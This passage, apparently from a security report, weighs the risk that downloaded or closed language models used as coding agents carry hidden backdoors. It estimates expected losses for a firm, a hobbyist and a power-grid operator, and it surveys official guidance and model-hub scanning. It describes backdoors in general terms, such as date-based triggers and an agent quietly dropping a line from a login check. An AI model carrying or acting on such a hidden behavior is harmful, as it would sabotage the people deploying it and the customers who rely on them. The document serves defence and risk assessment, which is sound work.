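or 16 times the earlier estimate. The first factor also stops being an average over all models. If the firm wins a contract with a defense supplier, somebody may publish a fine-tune meant for companies just like it. At a 5% chance, the loss would be $8,000 even with confinement.

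The damage the agent could do is the best factor to reduce first. An attacker has the least influence over it because the firm decides what the agent can access, and the firm can limit that access without knowing anything about the model.

### Comparing the alternatives

| Option | Who could have altered the model | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's fine-tune | Its uploader, any separate fine-tuner, and the base developer | Possibly better at the firm's tasks | Nobody to hold responsible |
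| The base model from its maker | The base developer | Fewest hands for a model the firm can keep | The developer may be under a foreign government's orders |
| An open-weight model from a known domestic developer | That developer, and the maker of any base underneath | Somebody the firm can question or sue | Fewer strong models to choose from |
| A closed model over the internet | The provider, at any time | Usually the best resistance to hijacking | The provider receives the firm's code |

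People who like running their own models tend to underrate closed ones. Providers often include guardrails and security monitoring, which the firm would otherwise have to supply. If hijacking is the larger risk, as in the illustrative figures, a closed model that is much harder to hijack could easily be the safest of the four.

A closed model can also have hidden behavior, and customers can't check it with Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which needs the model's files. The provider can also change the model overnight or withdraw it. A closed model also costs more. Claude Fable 5 averaged $13.41 per task on DeepSWE, and at that rate 5,000 tasks a year would cost about $67,000. The local model has no such fee, but the firm has to buy the workstation and deal with the bugs that a smaller model fails to fix.

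The best open-weight models need not be much less capable than proprietary models. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* cites a July 2026 analysis in which the UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The gap will be wider for a 27-billion-parameter model made to fit on one workstation.

The law firm Cooley warns in its guide for businesses, *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), that companies hosting their own open-weight models may also have no indemnity, a provider's contractual promise to cover certain legal losses. It therefore advises human review and technical checks of the model's output. An indemnity is worth having, but it pays only after the damage, and a company should check whether it covers a breach at all.

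A developer's nationality matters more as the agent gets more access. In *tech extra the model you downloaded*, siliconsandstudio calls country of origin a weak way to screen models, because a domestic vendor can also supply a poisoned file or adapter, and suggests looking at trust, authority, provenance and exit cost instead. "Weak" seems right for a confined agent. If choosing a domestic model cut the chance of a backdoor tenfold, the firm would save $9 a year with a confined agent and $900 with one that has full access.

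For this firm, the base model at level 2 seems sensible for ordinary bug fixing. When a task involves documents from strangers, a closed model with the same restrictions is probably better, if customers let the firm send their code out.

### Hobbyists and power grids

A hobbyist with $5,000 at stake has an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × 1 × $5,000 = $2.50, which isn't worth an hour of testing. The free precautions are still worth taking, which are downloading from the maker or a well-known repackager, not loading code, and running the agent on an old laptop or in a virtual machine. The worst mistake would be to run it on the computer that holds the family's email and saved passwords. ASD (2026), the Australian agency behind the joint guidance, similarly tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve their actions.

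An operator of a power grid has the opposite problem. If a hidden behavior could do $500 million of damage, the confined loss is

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $500,000,000 = $25,000.

But such an operator is the kind of target a hostile state would choose. If the chance of a backdoor is 1%, the trigger is certain to arrive and half of the attacks succeed, the expected loss is $2.5 million. The operator can't tell which of these estimates is closer to the truth, and its customers would bear much of the damage.

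The operator should keep language models of any origin away from the controls. A model can still summarize maintenance reports on an isolated network, or draft a procedure that an engineer checks line by line. For anything beyond that, the operator should require a signed record of the model's lineage and independent testing, and have separate equipment that physically prevents dangerous settings whatever commands the software sends.

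### What official guidance covers

National agencies largely agree on how to confine an agent. Their guidance has much less about whether the model inside it is hiding something.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns of poisoned training data and says that compromised outside components can be very difficult to detect. It doesn't explain how an organization could check downloaded weights for a backdoor. Its closest advice is to vary the conditions of an evaluation, including its timing, which might happen to expose a backdoor triggered by a date.

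Britain's National Cyber Security Centre includes models among the outside dependencies that organizations should manage, according to New Business. In *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, Greenberg quotes the center's rule that if an organization can't "understand, monitor or contain" an agent's actions, the agent isn't ready for deployment. Organizations can monitor and contain an agent, but understanding its actions is harder because an action may look reasonable until someone finds a line missing from a login check.

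American officials have recognized the problem but haven't yet told adopters what to do about it. In January, CAISI (2026) asked the public for good practices and named backdoor attacks among the dangers to agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project is adapting the government's standard list of security controls to AI. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence".) NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents, but by October 20 the project's page offered only an outline for predictive AI. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by December 18. The draft is meant to give later guides a common vocabulary, so adopters would still have to work out which checks to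 run.

The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. They define a control incident as significant action that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed, so a backdoor may fall outside the definition. If SilentCall's maker counts as an adversarial source, the upload wouldn't be a control incident, but the firm would want the same evidence and shutdown procedure as for one.

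The joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA is the most relevant to the firm because it focuses on open-weight models. It sorts their risks into 30 types and recommends signing, though signing can't expose a malicious publisher.

Keeping a model fixed also conflicts somewhat with keeping it up to date. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that builds on Kurt Gödel's logic, and says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Continuous updates make sense for filters and network rules, because attackers learn to get around them. But each new file of model weights could contain a new backdoor, so the firm would have to repeat its checks.

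### Checks that a small firm can't afford

Testing that costs too much for one firm can be worthwhile for thousands of firms together. Suppose a thorough examination of a popular base model costs $500,000 and finds half of all backdoors. It would save one firm that gives its agents full access $500 a year. If 10,000 such firms use the model, it would save them $5 million a year in total.

Model hubs and cloud companies are best placed to fund checks on open-weight models. They can train a clean version of a suspicious fine-tune for comparison, follow up thousands of scanner alarms, and warn everyone who built on a bad model. Microsoft already does some of this. In 2024, Dang, of the security company HiddenLayer, described how Microsoft used HiddenLayer's scanner to check outside models for malware and signs of tampering before adding them to the Azure catalog. Microsoft also had testers attack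 DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. The company still tells customers that no scan detects every malicious action and that they must decide for themselves which model providers to trust.

Unlike hubs, governments can test triggers based on secret intelligence and could require domestic developers to show inspectors their training data. They can also collect incident reports. If 20 companies report the same strange upload, an agency can look for a model they all used, provided each company recorded the hash of the file it was running and the base model that file came from.
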